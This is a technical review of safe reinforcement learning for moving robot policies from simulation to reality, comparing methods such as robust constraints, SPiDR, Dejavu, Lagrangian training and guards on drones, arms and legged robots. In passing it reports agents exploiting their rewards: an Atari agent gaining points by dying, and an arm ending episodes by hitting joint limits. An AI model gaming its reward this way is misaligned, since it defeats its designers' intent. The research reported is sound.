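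In the test, a simulated drone flies to a goal on the very edge of the safe region, so any overshoot counts as a violation. Rabiei and colleagues trained one policy and combined it with controllers of varying speed and damping, testing each from 100 starting points. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also tracked the commands worst.

This confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't test the size of the bound, which could easily be too weak to use on a long flight with many changes of command. The result does suggest assessing the lag separately, because an engineer can measure how well a drone follows its commanded tilt in open air, away from walls. However, the proof assumes the simplified model is right about everything except the lag, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind that the model omits. Rabiei and colleagues haven't tested the method on a physical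 drone.

### Training against the worst plausible dynamics

When engineers can't measure the simulator's error, they can list the dynamics they consider possible and require the policy to respect the limit under all of them. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. As far as they knew, nobody had investigated how a wrong model affects an agent's ability to respect its constraints after training.

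They propose two objectives. One of them, called RC for "robust constraint", is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{p' \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{p'}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible dynamics. The agent maximises its return under the ordinary model $p$ but has to meet the limit under the worst dynamics in the set. The other objective, R3C, also uses the worst case for the return. The dynamics that are worst for the return need not be the ones that are worst for cost, so under R3C the agent prepares for two different bad worlds at once.

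RC uses pessimistic estimates only for cost, which fits the need for safety estimates to be cautious and reward estimates to give correct rankings. Mankowitz and colleagues recommend it when changes in the dynamics affect the constraint much more than the return.

Both objectives fit into a Lagrangian method. The algorithm keeps separate critics for return and cost, and after each action the cost critic uses the worst next state that the set allows. This worst-case estimate also sets the weight on cost. To make the calculation possible, the method lets the worst case change from step to step, as though friction could be high at one moment and low at the next. That makes the agent more cautious than any single real environment would require.

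If the delivery robot's engineers think the collision rate on the fast route is between 3% and 5%, the worst case is 5%, and the robot ends up with the best safe policy. If they allow for rates up to 8%, it takes the fast route only 20% of the time and earns 6.80 per trip instead of 7.33. If they allow only for rates up to 4%, the robot breaks the limit. The method still requires a guess, but a range is easier to guess than a single number.

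Mankowitz and colleagues report that their methods respected constraints better than non-robust ones on six simulated tasks when a property, such as the length of a walker's torso, was changed for the test.

### Domain randomization and the average simulator

Domain randomization also trains on a range of simulators, but unlike robust training, it usually requires the cost to stay below the limit only on average across them. If the delivery robot trains on fast-route collision rates spread evenly between 3% and 5%, it learns to meet the limit for the average rate of 4% and takes the fast route 43% of the time. On real streets it collides on 2.4% of trips, even though the true fast-route collision rate is within the training range.

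As and colleagues prove that the problem remains however close the simulators are to reality. In their counterexample, an agent chooses once between two actions. Each may lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. Suppose action A leads to the first state with a probability of 51% in every simulator and 52% in reality, while action B leads there with a probability of 50% in every simulator and 51% in reality. The cost limit equals A's expected cost in the simulators. Training picks A because its expected reward is higher, but in reality A exceeds the limit, while B would have met it.

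That violation is only about 2% of the limit, so the counterexample rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that domain randomization is dangerous. The experiments are more worrying. When As and colleagues widened the range of throttle strengths for a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the car still broke its limit in the test environment. The training model left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and no change in throttle strength can reproduce them.

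### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

As and colleagues instead propose SPiDR, which keeps domain randomization and adds a penalty to the cost. They start from a version of the simulation lemma that measures the simulator's error by Wasserstein distance rather than total variation. Total variation counts a simulator that puts the car a millimetre from its true position as completely wrong, at least if both predictions are certain, whereas the Wasserstein distance counts it as a millimetre wrong. A millimetre matters more at the edge of a cliff, so the resulting bound also depends on how sharply the future cost can change between nearby states.

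The agent trains as follows:

1. It takes an action in one of many randomized simulators.
2. A group of other simulators, each with its own parameters, predicts the next state from the same state and action.
3. The algorithm calculates the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds the variances to get the disagreement $v(s,a)$.
4. The agent's cost for the step becomes $\tilde c = c + \lambda\, v(s,a)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.
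5. Any standard constrained algorithm then trains the policy, with the original limit applied to $\tilde c$.

For a pole balanced on a cart, the simulators' predictions differ most when the pole is nearly upright, because a small difference in force can determine which way it falls. A policy can usually reduce the penalty for this difference in predictions by acting more gently.

The guarantee requires the penalty to cover the simulator's error, but disagreement only measures how far the simulators are from each other. As and colleagues therefore assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators, and that the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread. A large enough $\lambda$ then covers the error. But the simulators can all be wrong in the same way, as SOOPER's neural networks can, and the penalty is then small even though the error is large. As and colleagues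 acknowledge that the variance underestimates the error when the predictions are all the same.

Choosing the penalty $\lambda$ is the other weakness, because its correct value depends on the real system. The recommended procedure is to start with $\lambda$ about as large as the largest possible cost, run the policy on the real machine, and lower $\lambda$ step by step until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, the first real run is safe, as claimed. After that, the engineer relies on real trials to find out how much further $\lambda$ can be lowered.

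### How SPiDR performed on other simulators and on robots

As and colleagues trained policies for six simulated tasks and tested them under altered dynamics. SPiDR respected the limit on all six, while ordinary domain randomization and training on a single simulator failed on all six. A robust method called RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the walking and balancing tasks. On the race car task, where the training simulator left out tyre forces, only SPiDR met the limit. This is encouraging because the simulator had the wrong structure, not just the wrong parameter values. It also shows that the method can work even when the theory's assumptions are not fully met.

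On the physical race car, domain randomization broke the limit by a wide margin and earned less reward because the car kept overshooting its target. SPiDR avoided the overshoot by driving more slowly. The other machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow walking commands without bending any joint into the outermost 25% of its range. Domain randomization met this limit in simulation but broke it on the robot. SPiDR met it in both and completed all ten trials without a fall. RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU ran with default settings and without domain randomization, so the comparison probably overstates SPiDR's advantage.

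As and colleagues also tried lowering the limit in simulation, the simple repair from the delivery robot example. On the real race car, even a simulated limit of zero wasn't enough, partly because the training algorithm never reached zero cost. A uniform margin also applies the same caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR concentrates caution where the simulators disagree.

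SPiDR requires modest extra computation. On the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators in the group, it stayed safe with at least eight, and using up to 32 added little training time. When the policy received only camera images, the algorithm calculated the disagreement from the simulator's internal state, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

### Reducing caution after deployment

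SPiDR sets the agent's level of caution before the agent encounters the real system, and that level stays fixed until someone retrains the policy. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) instead has the agent start cautiously and become less cautious as it learns which environment it is in.

During training in many simulators, a neural network learns to summarise a batch of recent experience in a few numbers, which might reflect how slippery the floor is or how strong the motors are. The policy receives this summary along with the state. The critics learn the whole distribution of future cost instead of just its average, so at deployment the agent can judge an action by its average cost in the worst cases only. On the delivery robot's fast route, the average cost is 0.05 per trip, but it is 0.5 over the worst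 tenth of trips, because that tenth contains all the collisions. The agent starts by averaging over a small fraction of the worst outcomes, and includes more of the ordinary outcomes as real data make the summary more accurate.

Han and Feng prove that an agent using plain averages has a real cost of at most

$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in the summary after $N$ real steps, and $L_c$ is how strongly that error affects cost. The agent is safe if judging actions by their bad outcomes saves at least $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$.

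The theorem guarantees that a suitable level of caution exists once $N$ is large enough. Before that, when the agent has the least information about its environment, there may be no safe level. Han and Feng choose the starting level from simulations and assume that the real environment falls within the range of environments the agent trained on.

Their tests used 64 new simulated environments, some of them well outside the training range:

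| Method | Navigation task (limit 10): cost / reward | Driving task (limit 20): cost / reward |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 / 50 | 16.8 / 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 / 43 | 18.5 / 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 / 83 | 21.6 / 405 |
| Single simulator | 29.6 / 91 | 31.0 / 284 |

The adaptive method had the lowest cost on both tasks and got higher rewards than SPiDR, although rewards on the driving task varied so much between runs that the difference there may not be meaningful. When Han and Feng removed the adjustment and let the agent use plain averages from the start, its cost on the navigation task began above the limit and fell below it only as data came in. The method is meant to keep cost within the limit during this early period, and it did so in these simulations.

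In Han and Feng's tests, SPiDR slightly exceeds the limit on the navigation task, although As and colleagues found it safe on a version of the same task. Han and Feng used a different training algorithm and more extreme test environments, and either could explain the different results. Either way, SPiDR's safety depends on choices that an engineer would have to get right without seeing the real system.

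### Dejavu's test on real data

All of these methods try to make the simulator's evaluations reliable. Dejavu instead evaluates each candidate policy using real data recorded from the safe policy it would replace. Each round has five steps.

The candidate policy starts as a copy of the current policy and trains in the simulator, with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy. It is then frozen.

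**Reweight the records.** The current policy $\pi$ collects real episodes. For each step, Dejavu multiplies together the candidate's probability of every action so far, divided by the current policy's:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)} .$$

It then multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\rho_t$. On average, the reweighted total equals the cost of the candidate $\tilde\pi$. Suppose the delivery robot now takes the fast route on 20% of trips, and a candidate would take it on a third. Each fast trip then counts 1.67 times and each slow trip 0.83 times. Fast trips with a collision make up 1% of the records, and slow trips with a collision make up 0.4%. The estimate, which uses no simulated collision rate, is therefore $1.67 \cdot 1\% + 0.83 \cdot 0.4\% = 2\%$, the candidate's true collision rate.

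The weights can grow very large over many steps. If the candidate is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the final weight is almost 14,000. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, at about 2.7 in the experiments.

**Bet against the candidate being unsafe.** An operator would like to check the estimate as data arrive and stop as soon as it looks good. With an ordinary confidence interval this is cheating, because every extra look is another chance to be lucky. Dejavu uses a bet instead. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each episode that the reweighted cost will be below the limit:

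$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_n\,(m - Y_n)\bigr).$$

Here $Y_n$ is the reweighted cost of episode $n$, $m$ is the limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier episodes. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the capital can't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the operator checks it or when they stop.

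With an allowed error of 5%, the candidate replaces the current policy when the capital reaches 20. If the data budget runs out first, the current policy stays, and the next candidate is tested on the same records plus any new ones.

Dejavu divides a fixed failure budget among its tests, because a 5% risk at every test would add up over years of updates. It splits the budget, 7.5% in the experiments, into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. Each deployment of a policy gets one share, which covers all the tests of its possible successors. When a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses the error allowance from its test for the next candidates. The reasoning is that if the approved policy is safe, the test made no error and used none of the budget. If it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and the calculation has counted that failure. During an unbroken run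 of approvals, the allowance per test settles at about 4.8% instead of shrinking toward zero.

The probability that Dejavu ever deploys a policy with an expected cost above the limit is at most 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the first policy was unsafe.

### What simulator errors cost under Dejavu

A poor simulator doesn't invalidate the test, but it produces candidates that fail it or need a lot of data to pass. Whether a candidate passes, and how much data it needs, depends on its slack, which is how far its real cost is below the limit. When costs are noisy, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of episodes required. The simulation lemma guarantees a slack of at least the candidate's margin below the limit in simulation, minus the simulator's error.

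The delivery robot's original candidate has a real collision rate of 3.2%, so its slack is negative and more data would make its approval less likely. If the engineers train with a simulated limit of 1.2%, the new candidate takes the fast route on 28% of trips and has a real collision rate of 1.76%. By the paper's formula, approving it with a 5% error allowance would take at least 23,000 trips on average, using records from the current policy, which takes the fast route on 20% of trips. The current policy would have more than 300 collisions over those trips, though they are within its limit and would have happened without the test.

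The cap on the weights weakens the guarantee. The proof assumes that no weight ever reaches the cap, but some did in these runs, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them. When a weight is capped, the test underestimates the cost and could pass an unsafe policy. Uncapped weights average exactly 1, so the shortfall from 1 after capping shows how much the test ignored. The capped average was 0.98, 0.92 and 0.80 on the three benchmarks. If it were 0.80 at every step, the test could in the worst case miss a cost of about 20, against a limit of 5. The missed cost is probably much smaller, because the cap removes least in the early steps, which count most.

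### Dejavu's three benchmarks

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* reports 20 training runs on each of three tasks. A two-legged "half-cheetah" should run fast but incurs a cost above 3.21 metres per second. A point robot has to reach goals among 16 hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost for each icy tile it steps on. The "real" environment in each task is another simulator, and the training simulator is deliberately too optimistic. In IcyLake, for example, its success parameter is 0.5, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the "real" environment.

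Dejavu stayed within its promised failure rate on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method, HCPI, also tests candidates on recorded data, but it hardly improved on its starting policy. CPO, a standard constrained algorithm that learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

SPiDR was also safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. The comparison is uneven in both directions. SPiDR trained without real data, while Dejavu used most of its real-step budget, which was 10 million steps on the two robot tasks and 1 million on IcyLake. But SPiDR's penalty weight had to be tuned to each "real" environment, and the trial runs for that tuning aren't counted here. On IcyLake, the recommended starting weight was so high that no policy could meet the limit. The two methods can also be combined, with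 SPiDR supplying the candidates and Dejavu testing them.

### Why the test data can't also teach the reward

Dejavu's proof requires that nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current policy's real data. Otherwise, training could find a candidate that looks safe only because of chance patterns in that data.

The current policy collects accurate rewards while it runs, but the next candidate is not allowed to learn from those data. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to learn safety in simulation and reward in reality. In the benchmarks, candidates learned both reward and cost in a simulator that had the correct reward function and whose only error was in the dynamics. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would perform on a task like wiping a whiteboard, where the simulator has no ink and so cannot compute the correct reward.

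The operator could split the records between training and testing. HCPI does this, using a fifth of the episodes for training, and its slow progress suggests that splitting can slow learning considerably, although its weaker test may also contribute. The proof still holds if candidates learn from the records of earlier policies, because each new policy starts a new set of records. Real rewards could then improve the simulator-trained policy with a delay of one deployment, but if no candidate ever passes the test, the first policy's rewards can't be used for training.

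The rule covers test results as well as data. An engineer who sees a candidate fail and then trains a more cautious one has used the records to choose the new candidate. Fixing a sequence of increasingly cautious candidates in advance, and testing them in order until one passes, would avoid the problem.

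## Learning reward and safety together or in the opposite order

Most constrained algorithms learn from reward and cost at the same time, in the same environment. Even methods with separate simulated and real stages often do this within a stage. For example, the candidates that Dejavu tests learn from both signals in one simulator. Joint learning has the advantage of estimating cost for the agent's current policy, so the estimate is less likely to go out of date when the agent enters new states in pursuit of reward. The drawback, as Ray and colleagues note, is that an agent with no model of its environment and no stored experience has to keep causing unsafe events to learn about them.

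### Searching for the right fine

A fixed fine fails the delivery robot partly because nobody knows the right fine in advance. The Lagrangian method searches for it during training. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $\lambda$ the fine per unit of cost. The method works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

and alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy with $\lambda$ held fixed, which is ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then adjusts the fine, with a step size $\alpha$:

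$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

Suppose the delivery robot starts with no fine and $\alpha = 1000$. It always takes the fast route, where its collision rate of 0.05 is 0.03 above the limit, so the fine rises by 30 per update. When the fine reaches 90, the slow route becomes the better choice. That route is 0.015 below the limit, so the fine drops to 75 and the robot returns to the fast route. From then on, it alternates between one update on the fast route and two on the slow one.

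Averaged over the cycle, the robot takes the fast route a third of the time, exactly as the best policy does, but it never has that policy at any point in the cycle. An engineer who stops training and deploys the current version gets a robot that collides on either 5% or 0.5% of trips. Neural network policies change more gradually, so their swings are usually smaller, but they can still alternate in the same way.

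Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, tries to meet the limit at every update instead. Let $\Delta$ be the change to the policy's parameters, and let $g$ and $b$ describe how return and cost respond to small changes. CPO chooses the change by solving

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c + b^{\top}\Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta .$$

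The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are only reliable nearby. $H$ measures how much a change alters the action probabilities. The solution includes a penalty on cost, so CPO calculates a new penalty at each update instead of adjusting the old one. CPO approximates cost as linear, so if the true cost curves upwards, the new policy can break the limit even when the calculation predicted it wouldn't.

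### From Safety Gym to SafeLIBERO

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared these methods on 18 Safety Gym environments. Three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with either a moderate or a high density of hazards. The limit allowed 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that improve a policy in small steps, and each ran with and without a Lagrangian fine. The results are averages relative to unconstrained PPO:

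| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian fine | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian fine | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return, largely because it exceeded the cost limit, a failure Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. This result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and Achiam worked on both papers. The new test left out a learned failure predictor that the original had used. The researchers had also tuned every algorithm by hand, so they cautioned against treating the figures as the best each algorithm could do.

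The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. With a Lagrangian penalty, TRPO earned 57% of PPO's return on the simple point robot but only 5% on the four-legged doggo. Unconstrained algorithms taught the doggo to walk, so its body doesn't explain the low return. The penalty probably discouraged the movements the doggo needed to practise, because a robot that can't yet walk has little reward to gain from moving and may run into hazards.

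The trade-off looks different on current robot benchmarks. In *SafeLIBERO*, a simulated arm must follow instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate" without touching an obstacle. The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares methods that all started from the same policy, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. PPO, trained on reward alone, completed the task in 54.1% of attempts and did so without contact in 39.9%. SafeVLA, trained on reward and cost jointly, completed it in 54.3% of attempts and did so without contact in 45.0%.

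Here the constraint improved safety with almost no loss in average task success. One reason is that hitting an obstacle often ruins the task too, by knocking the object away or loosening the grip. Another is presumably that the arm could already roughly do the task. Some trade-off remained on the longest tasks, where SafeVLA completed 38% of attempts and PPO 49%. Even the best method in the comparison completed only 53.3% of attempts safely.

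### Practising among walls before meeting people

If an agent must have accidents to learn reward and safety together, most of them can happen in a harmless environment before it continues training in the one that matters. Knight and Achiam (2020) tested this in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using robots that earn reward for moving down a cluttered hallway and incur a cost for touching obstacles. The robots first trained on both signals among walls, using a Lagrangian method with separate critics for return and cost. They then continued training on both signals in a hallway with either poles or simulated people, whose movements came from motion-capture recordings.

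Before any further training, the transferred policies compared as follows with policies trained from scratch in the new hallway:

| Robot and obstacles | Trained from scratch: return / cost | Transferred: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, poles | 1,090 / 0.4 | 756 / 1,000 |
| Point robot, people | 1,040 / 16 | 935 / 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 / 1.8 | 877 / 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 / 2.2 | 946 / 3.9 |

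The training limit corresponds to a cost of about 10 over a full episode, so three of the four transfers were safe immediately. The fourth failed completely, with a cost of 1,000. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, which suggests that the point robot spent them pressed against a pole. It had never encountered round obstacles, and Knight and Achiam had warned that a robot could get stuck between such obstacles. The test with people may be easier than it looks, because a robot incurs a cost only for its first contact with each person, so a similar mistake there would add little to the total.

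With further training, the transferred doggo reached about the same return as a doggo trained from scratch and incurred far less total cost in the new hallway. The policy also received its latest reward and cost as inputs, which allowed it to step back after a collision. Without these inputs, small errors in the cost estimate could leave the robot leaning on a wall and incurring a cost at every step. Adding the inputs is a simple way to use real costs before the critic has learned from them.

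Knight and Achiam credit the similarity between the hallways for most of the success. Both hallways are simulated with the same physics, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the obstacles but not the effect of errors in the simulator.

### What happens when a real arm learns only from reward

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a policy on reward and cost jointly in randomized simulations, then keep adapting it to both on a real industrial KUKA arm. The algorithm reduces only cost when cost is clearly above the limit and improves only reward when cost is clearly below it. Near the limit, it combines the two updates, and if they conflict, it first removes the part of each that works against the other.

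In the main task, the arm moves its tip to one of four targets while keeping two joints within their limits. After simulation, it practised each target separately for only 100 real episodes. When it adapted to reward alone, the arm got slightly closer to its targets at first, but it also sped up, overshot and hit its joint limits, and it did not recover. Adapting to both reward and cost, it met a cost limit ten times stricter than the one in simulation and still improved its reward.

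This result matters for any plan to learn safety in simulation and then train only on reward in the real world. The policy had learned caution, but further training on reward erased it because nothing in the real-world stage preserved it. A frozen safety critic or a fallback policy might have preserved it, but the experiment included neither.

The design of the task probably exaggerates the failure. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, and hitting a joint limit ends the episode, so the arm can avoid further negative reward by hitting one. The cost signal discourages this by penalizing the arm for its distance from the target multiplied by the time remaining.

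To study forgetting, Josifovski and colleagues also compared training with and without a penalty for changing the network weights that had mattered most in simulation. Without the penalty, the arm adapted faster to the current target but did worse on the others. The version with the penalty and both signals was the only one to improve on the policy learned in simulation across all four targets.

In a later test of the full method on grasping a box, real grasp success rose from 20% to 60% and the average safety penalty fell to zero. These figures come from only five training runs, and the grasping test didn't include adaptation to reward alone.

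### Fine-tuning in one direction

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, use a different restraint. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot learns a gait in simulation, and its policy network is then frozen. On the target system, the robot trains only a small correction to each layer. If $W_0$ is a layer's frozen weight matrix, the layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

apart from a scaling factor. In the smallest version, called rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, that means learning 512 numbers instead of 65,536. A recovery policy, trained in randomized simulations to bring the robot back to a stable stance, takes over when the body leaves a safe region that people defined by hand. The method therefore learns its fallback in simulation and its reward in both places, and it has no separate cost signal for the gait to learn from.

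The main safety test moved the robot from one physics simulator to another. It measured the average number of failures, such as falls, during fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 correction, with recovery policy | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The recovery policy prevented many failures, and restricting the correction prevented most of the rest. Daneshmand and colleagues think the restriction keeps the policy from learning violent, rapidly alternating commands. They didn't test the restricted correction without the recovery policy, so it's unclear how safe it would be by itself. The reported 46.5% reduction in training time is an average of these simulator-to-simulator results, 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping.

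The real robot practised only the jump. Its average reward rose from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, but stalled near −15 when training updated all the weights with the same recovery policy. This supports the claim that a small correction can be enough, though a stair or a pile of rubble might require a larger one.

SLowRL also provides evidence about which estimates remain useful when the environment changes. When the researchers froze the reward critic and adapted only the policy, learning failed because the critic's estimates still reflected the old simulator's physics. They also report that learning the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective, for much the same reason. They give no figures for this, but it agrees with Google's experience on its four-legged robot, where hand-set bounds interrupted the task far less than a critic trained in simulation.

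### A free learner with a guard

Some designs keep the two jobs apart inside a single training loop. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, let one component, the learner, pursue reward without any safety term. A second component, the guard, checks each proposed action against a rule and carries out the nearest permitted one:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 .$$

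If the rule allows a car to steer by at most 20 degrees and the learner proposes 30, the car steers by 20. The critic also counts only permitted actions from the next state onwards when it estimates a state's value, so the learner doesn't pursue rewards that the guard would prevent it from reaching.

Cai and colleagues prove that, for a given rule, repeated updates of this kind converge to a single set of values. The method learns reward from recorded and live play, but a person has to supply the rule, so it doesn't learn what is unsafe.

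On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the method averaged 3.02 across 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of live play in each. The best competing method scored 2.69. In a separate test on five games, the guard beat a Lagrangian method in all five. In Bank Heist, for example, it scored 1,346 points against 846. Removing the guard lowered the score in all six games tested. Keeping the guard but letting the critic count forbidden actions lowered the score almost as much, and in two of the six games lowered it more.

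These results suggest that the critic needs to take the guard into account, as do SOOPER's early endings. They are weaker evidence about safety. Losing a life in Atari usually loses points, so a rule against it tends to raise the score. Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite in Road Runner, where the agent could gain points by dying. In one test, the guard ran for a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, more than twice as long as the next best method. The violations mean that the rule missed some unsafe outcomes or that the guard did not always apply it.

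### Separate predictions in an imagined world

*SafeDojo* learns reward and safety with separate networks. Training takes place inside a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen if the robot arm made given movements. A classifier uses the generated frames to assess whether the task has succeeded. Another network uses the world model's internal state and the proposed movements to predict the probability of touching an obstacle in each of the next eight steps.

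For each set of tasks, the world model and the two predictors learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions. The real arm contributed only collision-free demonstrations, 50 per task, which helped to adapt the system to the physical tasks. The system therefore learned about collisions entirely from simulation. The policy didn't practise for reward by trial and error on the real arm, so this is not the full split arrangement.

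To improve the policy, SafeDojo imagines 16 attempts from the same starting point and scores each relative to the group. If $\hat{A}^r_i$ is how far attempt $i$'s reward lies above the group average, in standard deviations, and $\hat{A}^c_i$ is the same for cost, then the policy learns to favour attempts with a high value of

$$\hat{A}^r_i - \lambda\,\hat{A}^c_i .$$

A Lagrangian update adjusts the weight $\lambda$. Because the attempts are scored relative to one another, if all 16 are equally dangerous, $\hat{A}^c_i$ is zero for each and the policy gets no push towards safety, however large $\lambda$ is.

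On SafeLIBERO's training layouts, SafeDojo completed 53.3% of attempts without contact, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA. On new layouts, where the obstacle was farther away but in the arm's path, the rates were 49.6% and 49.5%. The difference was much larger in tests on a real arm, where SafeDojo was compared with WoVR, a method that uses a world model without a safety signal. Over 50 trials, WoVR completed 33 tasks but touched the obstacle in 22 of those, while SafeDojo completed 38 and touched it in 3. With ten trials per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

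In a test on one simulated task, the adaptive Lagrangian weight contributed less to safe completions than the contact predictor, which supplies the separate safety estimate. Removing the predictor cut safe completions from 48% to 38%. Replacing the adaptive weight with a fixed one cut them only to 46%, and total completions rose from 60% to 68%.

The starting weight mattered more. Safe completions were 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The algorithm could adjust the weight in every case, but training lasted between 20 and 100 updates, and each update changes the weight by only 0.005 when predicted cost is 0.1 below the limit. The designer was therefore still largely setting the weight by hand.

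### Task first, restrictions later

The doggo's failure in Safety Gym suggests a different order: let the agent learn the task, then ask it to behave well. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, such as penalties for jerky or strenuous movement, and combine them as

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}} .$$

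The agent starts with $w = 0$. Once its task reward stops improving, $w$ rises gradually to the value the designer wants. The algorithm stores the two parts separately, so it can rescore old experience with each new weight instead of discarding it.

In four simulated manipulation tasks with a final weight of 0.25, agents that learned the task first succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for agents trained on the full reward from the beginning. The timing of the switch made little difference, provided the first phase was long enough. With a final weight of 0.75, though, success dropped to nearly zero for both groups, so learning in stages doesn't make up for a badly chosen weight.

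Freitag and colleagues point out that smoothness and effort have no natural limit, so they trade these off against the task instead of constraining them. Using the same order for collisions would mean ignoring them throughout the first phase. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would behave most dangerously at the start of training.

Shperberg and colleagues (2024) keep the constraints but relax them during training and tighten them by deployment. The delivery robot could train under a 5% collision limit, then meet the 2% limit before deployment. This would let it learn how much reward the fast route gives, which an overcautious robot might never discover. Training under the looser limit has to happen somewhere that can tolerate the extra collisions, and the policy still has to be tested under the 2% limit, because meeting the 5% limit doesn't show that it will meet the stricter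 one.

### Reading constraints from people's behaviour

The reverse arrangement learns safety from the real world and reward in a simulator. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can work this way if it infers constraints from experts acting in the real world, then trains a policy in simulation to optimise a known reward under those constraints. Learning the constraints doesn't require anyone to cause an accident, because the method infers them from what the experts avoid.

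One common way to do this, from around 2020, is maximum likelihood. The algorithm assumes that experts are more likely to choose paths with more reward, and looks for regions they avoid despite the reward. Suppose the simulator predicts that 40% of couriers would cut through a courtyard if it were allowed, but all ten observed couriers walk around it. With no constraint, the probability of this is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Adding a constraint that forbids the courtyard raises the probability to 1, about 165 times higher, which is good evidence for the constraint.

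If only 1% would have used the courtyard anyway, forbidding it makes the demonstrations just 1.1 times more likely. The method can therefore miss hazards away from the rewarding paths, and a robot with a new task may go through one.

Mistakes about reward also cause mistakes about safety. If the simulator leaves out a locked gate in the courtyard, the couriers' detour looks like caution, and the robot avoids a courtyard that is inconvenient but safe. That error is at least a cautious one. If the simulator instead makes a dangerous shortcut look slow, the slowness already explains why the experts avoid it, so the algorithm has no basis for inferring a safety rule.

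### The case for one combined signal

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026) argues for combining reward and safety into one signal. This position has a fair amount of theoretical support. Once the penalty weight in a Lagrangian method has settled, the agent trains on a single number, reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. If the designer can find a suitable multiple, a second critic and an adjustable penalty weight may be unnecessary, and they bring a risk of oscillation.

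A fine for collisions works best when no accidents are acceptable and a completely safe option exists. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route that earns 4 and never leads to a collision. Any fine above 400 per collision makes this route the best choice, because the slow route is then worth less than $6 - 0.005 \cdot 400 = 4$ and the fast route much less. Fines of 500 and 5,000 give the same policy, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value.

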